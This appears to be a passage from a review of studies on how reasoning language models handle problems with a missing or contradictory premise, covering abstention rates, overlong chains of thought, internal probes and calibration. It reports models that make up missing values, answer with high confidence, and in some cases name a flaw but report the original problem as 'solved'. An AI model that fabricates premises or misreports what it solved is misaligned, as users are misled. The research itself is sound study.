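| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 75 | 71 |
| s1.1 32B | 80 | 43 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before reinforcement learning | 79 | 67 |
| Tülu 3 70B, after | 79 | 66 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before reinforcement learning | 74 | 53 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after | 75 | 51 |

The two reasoning models abstained 20 and 28 percentage points less often than the models they came from, an average of 24 points and a relative drop of about a third. Most models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so the drop doesn't seem to reflect a correction of excessive caution. It also didn't always come with better answers. On both sets of word problems, the Llama instruct model got more than 97 percent of the answerable questions right. Its reasoning counterpart did slightly worse on those and also abstained less on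 the unanswerable ones.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified replies as abstentions or not, and its labels matched human labels 88 percent of the time. It could count a definite answer with a clear enough caveat as an abstention, so these figures don't measure silent hallucination alone. Classification errors are unlikely to account for gaps of 20 points or more.

A little of the difference may come from how the researchers ran the models. After s1.1 finished reasoning, they added "Final Answer:" before it replied, and they describe no such step for the instruct models. Like the ending of Kojima and colleagues' prompt, these words call for a definite answer.

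The Tülu rows isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and the loss there was only 1 or 2 points. The much larger drops came with more extensive changes, such as training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The Tülu results also show that some of the damage can come before any reasoning training. On questions that lacked a key detail, the ones most like missing-premise problems, abstention fell sharply when the base model first learned to follow instructions from example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that those examples included few questions of this type.

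Both kinds of model abstained more when given a general instruction at the start of the conversation to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification if a question was incomplete. Needless abstention did not rise significantly. So reasoning training had not removed the ability to abstain, though models with that training used it less without being told to. Making a model larger had almost no effect. The Llama 3.1 instruct models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained 66, 64 and 68 percent of the time, respectively.

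A September 2026 study by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeats the comparison with newer models and more pairs. They tested six reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each against an instruct version from the same family. They drew 500 test questions from QuestBench's word problems and their complete originals, and 500 from AbstentionBench. In the prompt, they warned every model that information might be missing and told it to stop reasoning immediately and abstain if so.

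Even with this warning, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. The instruct models as a group showed the reverse, mainly because of four of the six pairs. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training is responsible. Their main statistical test compares the gap between answering and abstaining, which would also widen if reasoning training only improved the answers. The test is therefore better evidence of a change in the balance between the two skills than of how far abstention fell.

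The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the instruct models' replies did not clearly differ in length. Yet the reasoning models usually identified what was missing within about the first quarter of the chain. Fan and colleagues had already reported such overlong chains in 2025.

None of these comparisons covers the frontier models of late 2026. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only fairly small, open models. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested commercial models in December 2025, the newest of which were GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 24-point drop was found in two models from early 2025, and developers have since had time to train against it.

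### How people compare

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave people some of the same questions to see whether missing information also makes humans think for longer. They recruited 126 native English speakers online and analysed the 83 who passed an attention check. The study used 24 questions, half arithmetic and half common sense, and each person saw six. Participants first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing.

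People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, although they did better on answerable ones, particularly in arithmetic. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people did. Overall, people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. In arithmetic they were, if anything, slightly quicker when information was missing, and clearly quicker than on the hardest complete problems, as one would expect if they stopped when they noticed that information was missing. People also took longer over questions that offered more points than over questions with no stated value.

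The comparison favours the humans in some ways. They saw an example of each type of question beforehand and had to decide whether each question was answerable before they could type anything. The models had a written warning but no such separate step. Excluding a third of the participants for inattention may also have raised the human scores. Response times include typing, so they are only a rough measure of thinking time. Tsvilodub and colleagues treat the results as a reference point, not as a general account of human reasoning.

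People also made a different kind of mistake. Participants who wrongly answered a question often relied on their own situation, for example by naming their own country's leader when asked "Who is the prime minister?" The models were more likely to estimate a missing number. In one chain, the model assumed a typical number of students for a campus and calculated from that. The person has a reason to think the questioner meant what they assumed, but nothing in the problem links the model's typical value to that campus.

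### What a matched comparison would need

A survey from October 2026 takes a stricter view of the evidence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, asked whether any study shows that a particular change to a model improves its reasoning and at the same time makes it less reliable about facts. Let Δ*R* be the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability, with higher scores better on both. The study must show that

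Δ*R* > *r* and Δ*F* < −*f*,

where *r* and *f* are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, and the researchers must choose both before they run the test. The statistical uncertainty must be small enough to support both inequalities at once. The two versions of the model must also differ only in the change under study. If the change happens at the time of use, such as a longer reasoning limit, the model and all its other settings have to stay the same. If it happens in training, both versions must start from the same model and share the rest of their training. Both must then face the same questions and the same graders.

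Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources against this standard, 34 from their own collection of 312 papers and reports and 24 from further searches. None met it, even without the requirements about margins and statistical uncertainty. The sources failed for different reasons. In one study of 12 pairs of models, factual accuracy rose after some kinds of reasoning training and fell after others, but the data, the rewards and the training method all changed together. Another study varied the length of reasoning, but it counted tokens instead of measuring whether reasoning improved, and how often its models answered also changed.

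The survey's result doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. Yu and colleagues say that failing the test leaves the trade-off unresolved, and that their review does not establish the absence of an effect across the field. The result also concerns factual reliability, and a model that recalls facts perfectly could still invent Quinn's age instead of abstaining when that premise is missing.

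If abstention is substituted for factual reliability, the comparison between s1.1 and Qwen 2.5 32B comes close to what the test requires. Both start from the same model, accuracy rose by 5 points, and abstention fell by 28. Differences in how the two models were run, such as the "Final Answer:" cue, seem too small to explain a drop of that size. But the comparison can't separate the effect of writing long chains from the effect of what the training examples contained. If nearly all of them were solvable problems with definite answers, the model may have learned that every problem has one. A model trained on the same problems with short answers and no chains could have learned the same thing.

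To separate the effect of long reasoning chains from the effect of training only on complete problems, researchers would need at least four copies of one instruct model. They would train two to write long chains and two to answer directly. One copy of each kind would train only on complete problems, and the other on a mixture that included problems with missing premises, where the correct reply is to abstain or give a conditional answer. All four would get the same number of problems and the same amount of training. The researchers would then test each copy on pairs of complete and incomplete problems, and repeat the whole procedure several times to rule out chance.

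If the copies that wrote chains fabricated more premises regardless of their training problems, working in steps would be the cause. If the copies trained only on complete problems fabricated more, with or without chains, the training problems would be the cause. Both could contribute, or long chains might do harm only when every training problem was solvable. To test whether the direction of the steps also matters, some copies would have to learn chains that start from the goal and list what it requires, with the same problems and rewards as the copies that work forward.

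## Do models notice that a premise is missing, and why do they go on?

A model that makes up Quinn's age may not have noticed that the problem doesn't give it, or may have written that the age is missing and gone on anyway. Fan and colleagues looked for the second pattern in the reasoning models of early 2025, using their four sets of problems: GSM8K and MATH problems with a premise deleted, stories with mismatched questions, and bare formulas.

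Five instruct models and seven reasoning models received the problems without any warning that something might be missing. The table shows the results for eleven of the models on the GSM8K set. Lengths are average token counts and include the chain of thought.

| Model | Type | Length, complete | Length, premise missing | Abstained, premise missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Instruct | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
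| Gemma 2 27B | Instruct | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | Instruct | 216 | 210 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | Instruct | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 449 | 762 | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
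| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |

The 1,896 for s1.1 may be wrong, because the paper prints exactly the same lengths on complete problems for another model, QwQ-32B.

Fan and colleagues call the extra length MiP-Overthinking, where MiP stands for "missing premise". They distinguish it from the overthinking that reasoning models show on complete problems, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote nearly six times as much as GPT-4o. MiP-Overthinking is the further 2,020 tokens that R1 wrote when a premise was missing. GPT-4o wrote about 200 tokens with or without the premise.

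Abstention rates separate the two types of model less clearly. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained most often, even though its replies more than doubled in length. The instruct models still answered about half of the incomplete problems. Their abstentions were responses to the missing premise rather than general caution, since GPT-4o abstained on only 0.5 percent of the complete versions.

Abstention varied far more with the kind of problem. On the mismatched stories, every instruct model abstained at least 92 percent of the time, and R1 abstained 84.3 percent of the time. On the competition problems from MATH, R1 abstained 3.8 percent of the time and wrote 7,268 tokens on average, but there were only 58 such problems. R1 abstained on 6 percent of the bare formulas. That figure may be too low, because the grader did not count a reply such as "ln(*a* + *b*)" as abstention.

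Later work confirms that chains grow when a premise is missing, though not always by as much. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models ask for missing information. When R1 didn't ask, its chains on incomplete MATH problems were just over twice as long as on complete ones. On Omni-MATH, a harder collection, they were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

### After the first doubt

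To test whether the models had detected the missing premise, Fan and colleagues split each chain into paragraphs and had GPT-4o judge whether each paragraph expressed doubt about an unstated condition. On the GSM8K set, 95.5 percent of R1's chains contained such a doubt. On average, it first appeared in the second paragraph, and the chain ran to about 54 paragraphs. Nearly every chain from QwQ-32B and s1.1 also contained a doubt, which appeared even earlier. The newer reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested also tended to identify the gap within about the first quarter of the chain.

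In one problem from Fan and colleagues, Kyle bought last year's best-selling book for $19.50, and the task is to find its original price. GPT-4o replied that the discount was needed, gave the formula and asked the user for the figure. R1 also noted that the problem mentions no discount. It then raised the possibilities that old bestsellers are usually reduced, that 25 percent is standard, that the question was really about sales tax, that an earlier question in a set had given the discount, and that the question was a trick. Between guesses it returned to the problem and repeated that the price was impossible to determine. It finally gave an answer based on an assumption.

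Most of these guesses are about what the questioner had in mind. s1.1 took such guessing further when asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, which has no defined value. It counted the letters in "gamma", then considered the positions of γ and Ξ in the Greek alphabet and the symbols' uses in physics, chemistry and a programming language. It settled on ancient Greek numerals, in which γ is 3 and Ξ is 60, and answered 63.

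Nothing in the problem can confirm or rule out such guesses, so the search has no natural end, and some chains never finish. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that blames forward reasoning) tested five reasoning models with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable problems on which each model abstained, made up an answer, or ran out of tokens. SUM contains competition problems and UMWP contains simple word problems.

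| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: made up | SUM: ran out | UMWP: abstained | UMWP: made up | UMWP: ran out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 27.8 | 55.3 | 30.7 | 53.3 | 16.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 25.0 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 36.0 | 16.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9 | 25.0 | 38.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 16.6 | 36.3 | 80.0 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 17.9 | 27.8 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 0.3 |

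Every model ran out of tokens more often than it made up an answer on the competition problems, while the reverse was true on the word problems. It is easy to fill in a missing price or age with a plausible number, but there is nothing obvious to try when a competition problem leaves an operation undefined. Difficulty may also explain some of the unfinished chains, since these models solved only 61 to 70 percent of the complete SUM problems.

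### Detecting the gap and acting on it

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, separate two ways of failing. The detection rate is the share of replies whose reasoning recognises that information is missing. The abstention rate is the share that abstain in the end. Abstention given detection is

(replies that detect the gap and abstain) ÷ (replies that detect the gap).

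Five people read 200 of the abstentions and found that the model had detected the gap in every one, so the researchers divide the abstention rate by the detection rate to get the share of detected gaps that led to abstention. The models in the table below had not been trained to abstain. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Detected | Abstained | Abstained, given detection | Detected but answered | Never detected |
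|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 47.1% |

Models detect missing premises more often than they abstain from answering. Gu and colleagues call this difference the detection-to-abstention gap, and they designed a training method, Judge-Then-Solve, to close it. But replies that noticed the missing premise and answered anyway make up only about a third of the first model's failures and two fifths of the second's. In the rest, the model never mentioned that anything was missing. For example, one geometry question asked how likely it is that three points all lie within a certain distance of each other, without saying how the points were chosen. The untrained model assumed the usual math-contest set-up and started calculating.

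Working forward could explain the failures in which a model never mentions the missing premise, but it did not prevent the model from detecting the gap in those where the model writes that a premise is missing and then answers anyway.

A detection rate of about half is hard to reconcile with the doubt that Fan and colleagues found in 95.5 percent of R1's chains. The two studies used different models and different problems, with Gu and colleagues adding questions on history, science and medical diagnosis. Gu and colleagues' judge also assessed each reply as a whole, whereas Fan and colleagues counted any chain with at least one doubtful paragraph. If a judge wrongly flagged 2 percent of paragraphs, it would flag about two thirds of 54-paragraph chains that contained no real doubt. However, such errors can't explain most of R1's result, because they would be spread along the chain rather than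 clustered near the second paragraph.

Huang and colleagues checked the chains of thought in which R1 failed to ask for a missing premise for two further things. Between 74 and 77 percent included a step that dealt with the gap, if only by assuming a value. R1 recognised that it needed to ask in only 21 to 24 percent. In one of those, it decided that requesting more details was the best approach and drafted a question, but its reply assumed that an equation had equal roots and gave an answer.

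Huang and colleagues conclude that models notice the missing premise but cannot ask about it. Their lower figure supports this for about a fifth of the failures. The higher figure is weaker evidence, because a model can assume a value without noticing that the problem left it out.

### Knowledge or habit?

Reasoning models write "maybe" and "wait" on complete problems too, so these doubts are evidence that a model has noticed a missing premise only if they are much rarer when nothing is missing. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues report how often models voice such doubts on complete problems. Gu and colleagues' judge was also told that every question it assessed lacked information, which may have made it more likely to conclude that a model had noticed the gap. People who labelled 300 of the replies agreed with the judge 96 percent of the time, but their guidelines followed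 the judge's instructions, so the same bias may have affected them.

The nearest thing to a control is Fan and colleagues' count of the words "perhaps", "maybe" and "might". R1 used them 4.3 times per chain when the problem was complete and 44.7 times when a premise was missing. Some of that increase is due to longer chains, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also rose, from about 3.5 to 14 for R1 and from about 4 to 17 for s1.1. If these words were only a habit, the rate should have been about the same in both kinds of chain.

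Not every model shows this contrast. Huang and colleagues counted steps containing "wait", "but", "check" or "alternative". Under one of their two prompts, Qwen3-Plus wrote about 85 such steps when it failed to ask for a missing premise and 87 on complete problems. Whether a model ends up asking for clarification is a clearer signal. R1 did so on only 0.4 to 3.8 percent of complete problems, depending on the prompt and the collection.

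A model can reach the correct verdict without finding the right gap. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. In one batch of 84 correct "not provable" verdicts, models named the fact that the researchers had removed only 34 times. In another 21, they blamed facts that were provable, and in the rest they gave a vague argument or none. GPT-5.5 also made the opposite error, declaring a necessary fact missing when it was on the list. OpenAI publishes only a summary of that model's reasoning, so the full chain may have been more accurate. These proofs were 22 steps deep, so some of the mistakes may have occurred only because a model lost track of the proof, which is much less likely on two-step problems like Trent's.

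The best-controlled evidence on recent models concerns contradictions. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair contained a valid problem and a version in which they had changed a single value or statement to make the situation physically impossible. Thirteen of the models rarely rejected a valid problem, and they named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections of impossible ones. The other model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 14 valid problems and 10 impossible ones, but each time it gave only the difficulty of the calculation as its reason, so its rejections don't show whether it had noticed a flaw.

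Several recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three others (Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject 12 of 90 between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 solved a corrected version and still reported the original as "solved". In one problem, the left end of a beam had to lift, but a gauge reading showed it moving down. Fable 5.1 pointed out the conflict, set the gauge reading aside and solved the rest. This is easier to defend than inventing an age for Quinn, because a solver can repair a contradiction by dropping a value but has to add one when a premise is missing.

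Whether a model objects to a missing fact also depends on how the fact comes up. In Madiraju's reading-comprehension test, Gemma-4-E2B pointed out that a fact was missing from the passage 94.7 percent of the time when the question asked for it, but only 52.7 percent of the time when the question asserted it. A model whose chain of thought already contains "Quinn is 20" is in the second situation.

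### Signals inside the model

A model might notice that a problem is unsolvable without writing it down. Yi Liu and colleagues tested for this by interrupting chains that were going to fail and making the model answer immediately. In more than half of the chains that would have run out of tokens, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. The researchers also asked the models at these points why the problem was unanswerable, and often got a correct explanation. This shows that the models could find the gap once told it was there, but they may not have found it before then.

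The researchers then examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p*(unanswerable) = σ(*θ* · *x*).

Here *x* is the list of activations, *θ* is the list of weights and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe learned its weights from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The researchers averaged its predictions over the tokens written so far and tested it on new problems.

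By the end of the chain, the probe was right more than 80 percent of the time for most models. It also worked on UMWP, although it was trained only on SUM. It did better on later parts of the chain, but it may only be detecting what the model has already written there. If a chain has already stated that the problem lacks information, the activations will reflect that sentence.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used two probes to try to separate knowledge from verbalization. They trained the knowledge probe to predict whether a problem was solvable, and the verbalization probe to predict whether the model's text treated it as solvable. The problems came from a set of 313 solvable ones and 1,102 altered versions that lacked a premise or contained a contradiction. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the knowledge probe scored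 0.66 to 0.87 across seven models, and the verbalization probe scored 0.83 to 0.94.

In the reasoning models, the knowledge probe did better than chance from the start of the chain and stayed roughly level, while the verbalization probe started lower and improved as the model approached its answer. This is consistent with the model detecting the gap early and determining what to write only later. One altered problem required two letters on a licence plate to be both different and the same. The knowledge probe classified it as unsolvable, but the verbalization probe classified it as solved, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170.

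Xiros and colleagues also found that replies with made-up answers differed from abstentions mainly on the verbalization probe. This is partly expected, because they trained that probe to predict whether a reply would abstain. The knowledge scores may also be too high. The researchers pooled data from several prompts, including one with a warning that the problem was probably unsolvable, which they used only with unsolvable problems. If the knowledge probe's training data included those examples, the probe could have learned to recognise the prompt.

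A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether models use what the probes find, Xiros and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that the probes associate with "unsolvable". In two Qwen models, this raised abstention on unsolvable problems. In the smaller one, it also raised abstention on solvable problems from about 1 percent to as much as 80 percent, unless the researchers applied it only where the knowledge probe already indicated a gap. The same push had no effect on abstention in Gemma and Llama, so only the Qwen results are evidence that internal knowledge of the gap can influence the reply.

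### Why the reply still ends in an answer

Some of the failure comes from how the prompt is worded. Huang and colleagues found that five reasoning models asked questions roughly a quarter of the time when given the problem alone, and roughly half the time when also told to ask if they needed information. Xiros and colleagues found that stronger hints that a problem might be unsolvable made models abstain more on unsolvable problems but only slightly more on solvable ones. Neither the instruction nor the hints supplied the missing premise or told the model to reason backward.

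Even when Yi Liu and colleagues allowed "I don't know" and forbade assumptions, four of their five models abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable SUM problems. They attribute this to low confidence. They interrupted chains of thought and, when the model wrote "I don't know", calculated a typical probability for the tokens in that reply. This probability was lower in chains that went on to fail than in chains that ended in abstention. The finding describes the failure more than it explains it, because a model that is less inclined to abstain will give those words a lower probability.

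Fan and colleagues suspect that models keep going instead of abstaining because their training rewards correct answers and doesn't adequately limit length. They also found that this habit transfers easily to another model, since an instruct model they trained on just 50 of R1's replies to unsolvable formulas began to write longer chains and abstain less.

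## How confident are answers that rest on a missing premise?

A user who reads "Trent is 22" might ask the model for its confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely such estimates match the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 70 percent confidence, about 70 of them are right.

Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 60 are right, and 20 answers with 60 percent confidence, of which 10 are right. It is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the larger group (90 − 75) and by 10 in the smaller one (60 − 50). The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

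0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 14 percentage points.

When Quinn's age is missing, a bare "90 percent" doesn't show which claim the model is rating. Confidence in "Trent is 22" should be zero if "correct" means "follows from the premises", but 1 percent if it means "matches the original problem" and Quinn could equally well be any age from 1 to 100. A model could also be fully confident that if Quinn is 20, then Trent is 22.

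### Three ways to measure confidence

The simplest measure is stated confidence, where the model writes down how sure it is. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had models choose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Stated confidence can be collected from any model, but the final reply can leave out doubts that came up in the chain of thought. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies that supported a false claim and found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning behind 57 percent of them.

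Another measure is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which reflects only the last step. Once a chain contains "Quinn is 20" and "Jane is 17", the model is almost certain to write 22 next, even if Quinn's age was doubtful. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured a calibration error of 36 points for answer probabilities on one set of questions. They explain that the model usually commits to an answer during its chain, which inflates the probability at the end. Still, these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other measure in the comparison.

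The third measure is agreement. The researcher samples several chains for the same problem and counts how many reach the same answer. This estimates

*p*(22 | *x*) = the sum over all chains of *p*(chain | *x*) × *p*(22 | *x*, chain),

where *x* is the problem. Unlike the answer's token probability, agreement takes into account how often the model chooses each age for Quinn. If three chains in ten assume that Quinn is 20 and the rest choose other ages, agreement on 22 is 30 percent, even though each of the three chains is nearly certain of 22 by its last step.

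### Agreement on a made-up value

Self-consistency means choosing the most common answer among sampled chains. It works well on complete problems because sound chains all reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to give different answers. When a premise is missing, the problem doesn't support any particular number. If nine of ten chains write "Quinn is 20" and so answer 22, agreement is 90 percent, but this measures only how likely the model is to supply 20 as an age in a word problem. Sampling more chains would not make 22 any better supported by the premises.

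Agreement among chains also doesn't show whether a premise is fabricated or common knowledge. Ten chains can agree because they all assume that a week has seven days, which is a fact, or that Quinn is 20, which is a guess. Someone has to check where the value came from to tell which it is.

Disagreement between sampled chains is a more useful sign of a missing premise, though it can also mean that a complete problem is hard. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that voting across samples improved calibration on tasks with several valid solutions. Voting might also help with missing premises, but only if the chains use different values for the missing information.

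Damani and colleagues add up a model's stated confidence across its different answers to one question. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100 percent. A model that gives 22 with 80 percent confidence in one chain and 32 with 70 percent confidence in another must be overconfident, whatever Quinn's age. The check needs no answer key, but it can't detect overconfidence when every chain uses the same made-up age.

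### Longer reasoning on answerable questions

Most research on reasoning and calibration uses questions that are hard but answerable, and the results conflict.

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four base models. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. That count may be slightly off, because the paper prints identical results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all six sets. The researchers also stopped chains of thought at eleven points and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. Calibration generally improved as the chain progressed in the reasoning models, but not in the others.

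The most helpful parts of the chain were those where the model explored alternatives and backtracked. When Yoon and colleagues had another model cut these passages from the chains of one reasoning model, the reasoning model's calibration error on trivia questions rose from 4 to 16 points, about as high as with no chain. Lengthening chains by adding the word "Wait" did not reliably help. On the Trent problem, a model could explore alternatives by trying several ages for Quinn, which would show that the answer depends on which age it picks.

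Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, also found that reasoning models were better calibrated than instruct models on mathematics, science and logic. On factual questions, however, the smaller reasoning models were mostly worse calibrated and rarely declined to answer. Across two sets of factual questions, the instruct model Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered, while two reasoning models built on the same base model left 76 and 63.

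The table compares that instruct model with one of the reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The trivia results come from Yoon and colleagues, and the rest come from Zeng and colleagues. The last column is the sum of the two before it. This sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every level. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average.

| Questions | Model | Correct | Calibration error | Average stated confidence |
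|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Instruct | 72% | 13 points | 85% |
| Trivia | Reasoning | 73% | 4 points | 77% |
| Competition mathematics | Instruct | 10% | 75 points | 85% |
| Competition mathematics | Reasoning | 66% | 24 points | 90% |
| Facts the instruct model left unanswered | Reasoning | 4% | 72 points | 75% |

On trivia, the reasoning model was about as accurate as the instruct model but less confident, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy. On competition problems, its calibration error was lower because it solved far more of them, though its confidence also seems to have been higher. Reasoning can't improve calibration this way on a missing-premise problem, because no definite answer follows from the premises given. The last row is the most worrying for such problems, because the reasoning model answered questions that the instruct model did not, and it was about 75 percent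 confident in answers that were nearly all wrong.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percent and lowered the calibration error by 5.5 percent. On obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and the calibration error rose much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, accuracy is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. That confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from low to high effort.

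Those questions resemble missing-premise problems in that further reasoning made the models more confident in wrong answers without leading them to correct ones. But the questions did have correct answers, and Mei and colleagues selected them because the models had failed to answer them correctly, so the result is only indirect evidence about missing premises.

Mei and colleagues gave each chain of thought to a fresh copy of the model and told it to look for flaws. This made o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 less overconfident, but it made Claude more overconfident.

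In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how confident climate scientists were in 300 statements from international climate reports. The model overestimated their confidence by 6 percent with no reasoning and by 21.3 percent with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. This measures how the model judges the scientists' confidence, not its confidence in its own answers, so it is weaker evidence about calibration than the title suggests.

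Web search helped much more than reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 48.7 percent of the statements correctly by reasoning alone and 89.3 percent with search. The reports print the scientists' confidence after each statement, so a search may have found the answers. Still, the comparison suggests that getting missing information helps a model more than thinking for longer. To get Quinn's age, the model would have to ask the user.

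*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence of two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, before and after they solved problems. Their confidence was often better calibrated afterward, but on logic problems Claude's calibration error rose from 34 to 47 points.

Comparing the two estimates could help when a premise is missing, because confidence stated before the chain can't rest on a premise the chain later invents. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give both estimates, and suggests that the earlier one may encourage a model to estimate whether it can solve the problem before it commits to a line of reasoning. If confidence on the Trent problem started low and jumped after "Quinn is 20", the jump would be a reason to check that step.

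### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning commonly gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess costs nothing and abstention never pays. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the stated confidence. At 90 percent confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the model earns most on average by stating *q* = *p*, and its expected reward is then *p*². So the best strategy is to give the likeliest answer and state its real chance of being right.

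The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Of these calibration experiments, this one is the closest to a test of missing premises. With the ordinary reward, the model answered 63.0 percent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 37 points, the same error that 100 percent confidence in every answer would produce. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1 percent and the calibration error was 3 points.

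Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training on the new reward did. When the researchers told the model trained on the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty, its error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained on the new reward had an error of 9 points even without such an analysis. On other kinds of questions, that model's error averaged 21 points, which was less than half the other model's but still large.

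Many of the questions with missing paragraphs were still answerable. If the test questions had the same mix as the training questions, the model must have answered at least 44 percent of the incomplete ones correctly to reach 63 percent overall. It could recall a fact or pick up a clue from another paragraph, but it can't work out Quinn's age in either way.

The new reward doesn't teach a model to abstain either. Suppose the answer key for the Trent problem depends on Quinn's age, which the model isn't given and which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Answering "Trent is 22, confidence 1 percent" earns an average reward of 0.0001, while abstaining with zero confidence earns nothing. The stated confidence would be accurate, but the answer still wouldn't tell the user that Quinn's age is missing. Yu and colleagues treat calibration and the decision to answer as separate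 things to evaluate because a system can detect its uncertainty and still give an answer it should have withheld.

### Entropy when a premise is missing

Gu and colleagues measured uncertainty on missing-premise problems and other questions with insufficient information. At each point in a reply, a model assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every token *v* that could come next. The entropy at that point is

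*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*).

Token entropy is zero if one token is certain. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 if they are equally likely.

Average entropy across all tokens in the replies was 0.36 for the untrained model, 0.39 after ordinary reinforcement learning on incomplete problems, and 0.63 after Judge-Then-Solve, which trains a model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. On the geometry question about three points, the untrained model's entropy was low while it calculated from its assumed set-up. The Judge-Then-Solve model had high entropy where it named the missing details, and then abstained.

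Gu and colleagues conclude that their training preserves uncertainty about the missing premise. The geometry example supports this, but the average entropies are weaker evidence. Entropy measures how predictable the next token is, given the text so far. After a fabricated premise such as "Quinn is 20", the arithmetic is highly predictable, so low entropy doesn't mean the answer has support. High entropy may only mean that there are several ways to phrase the same point.

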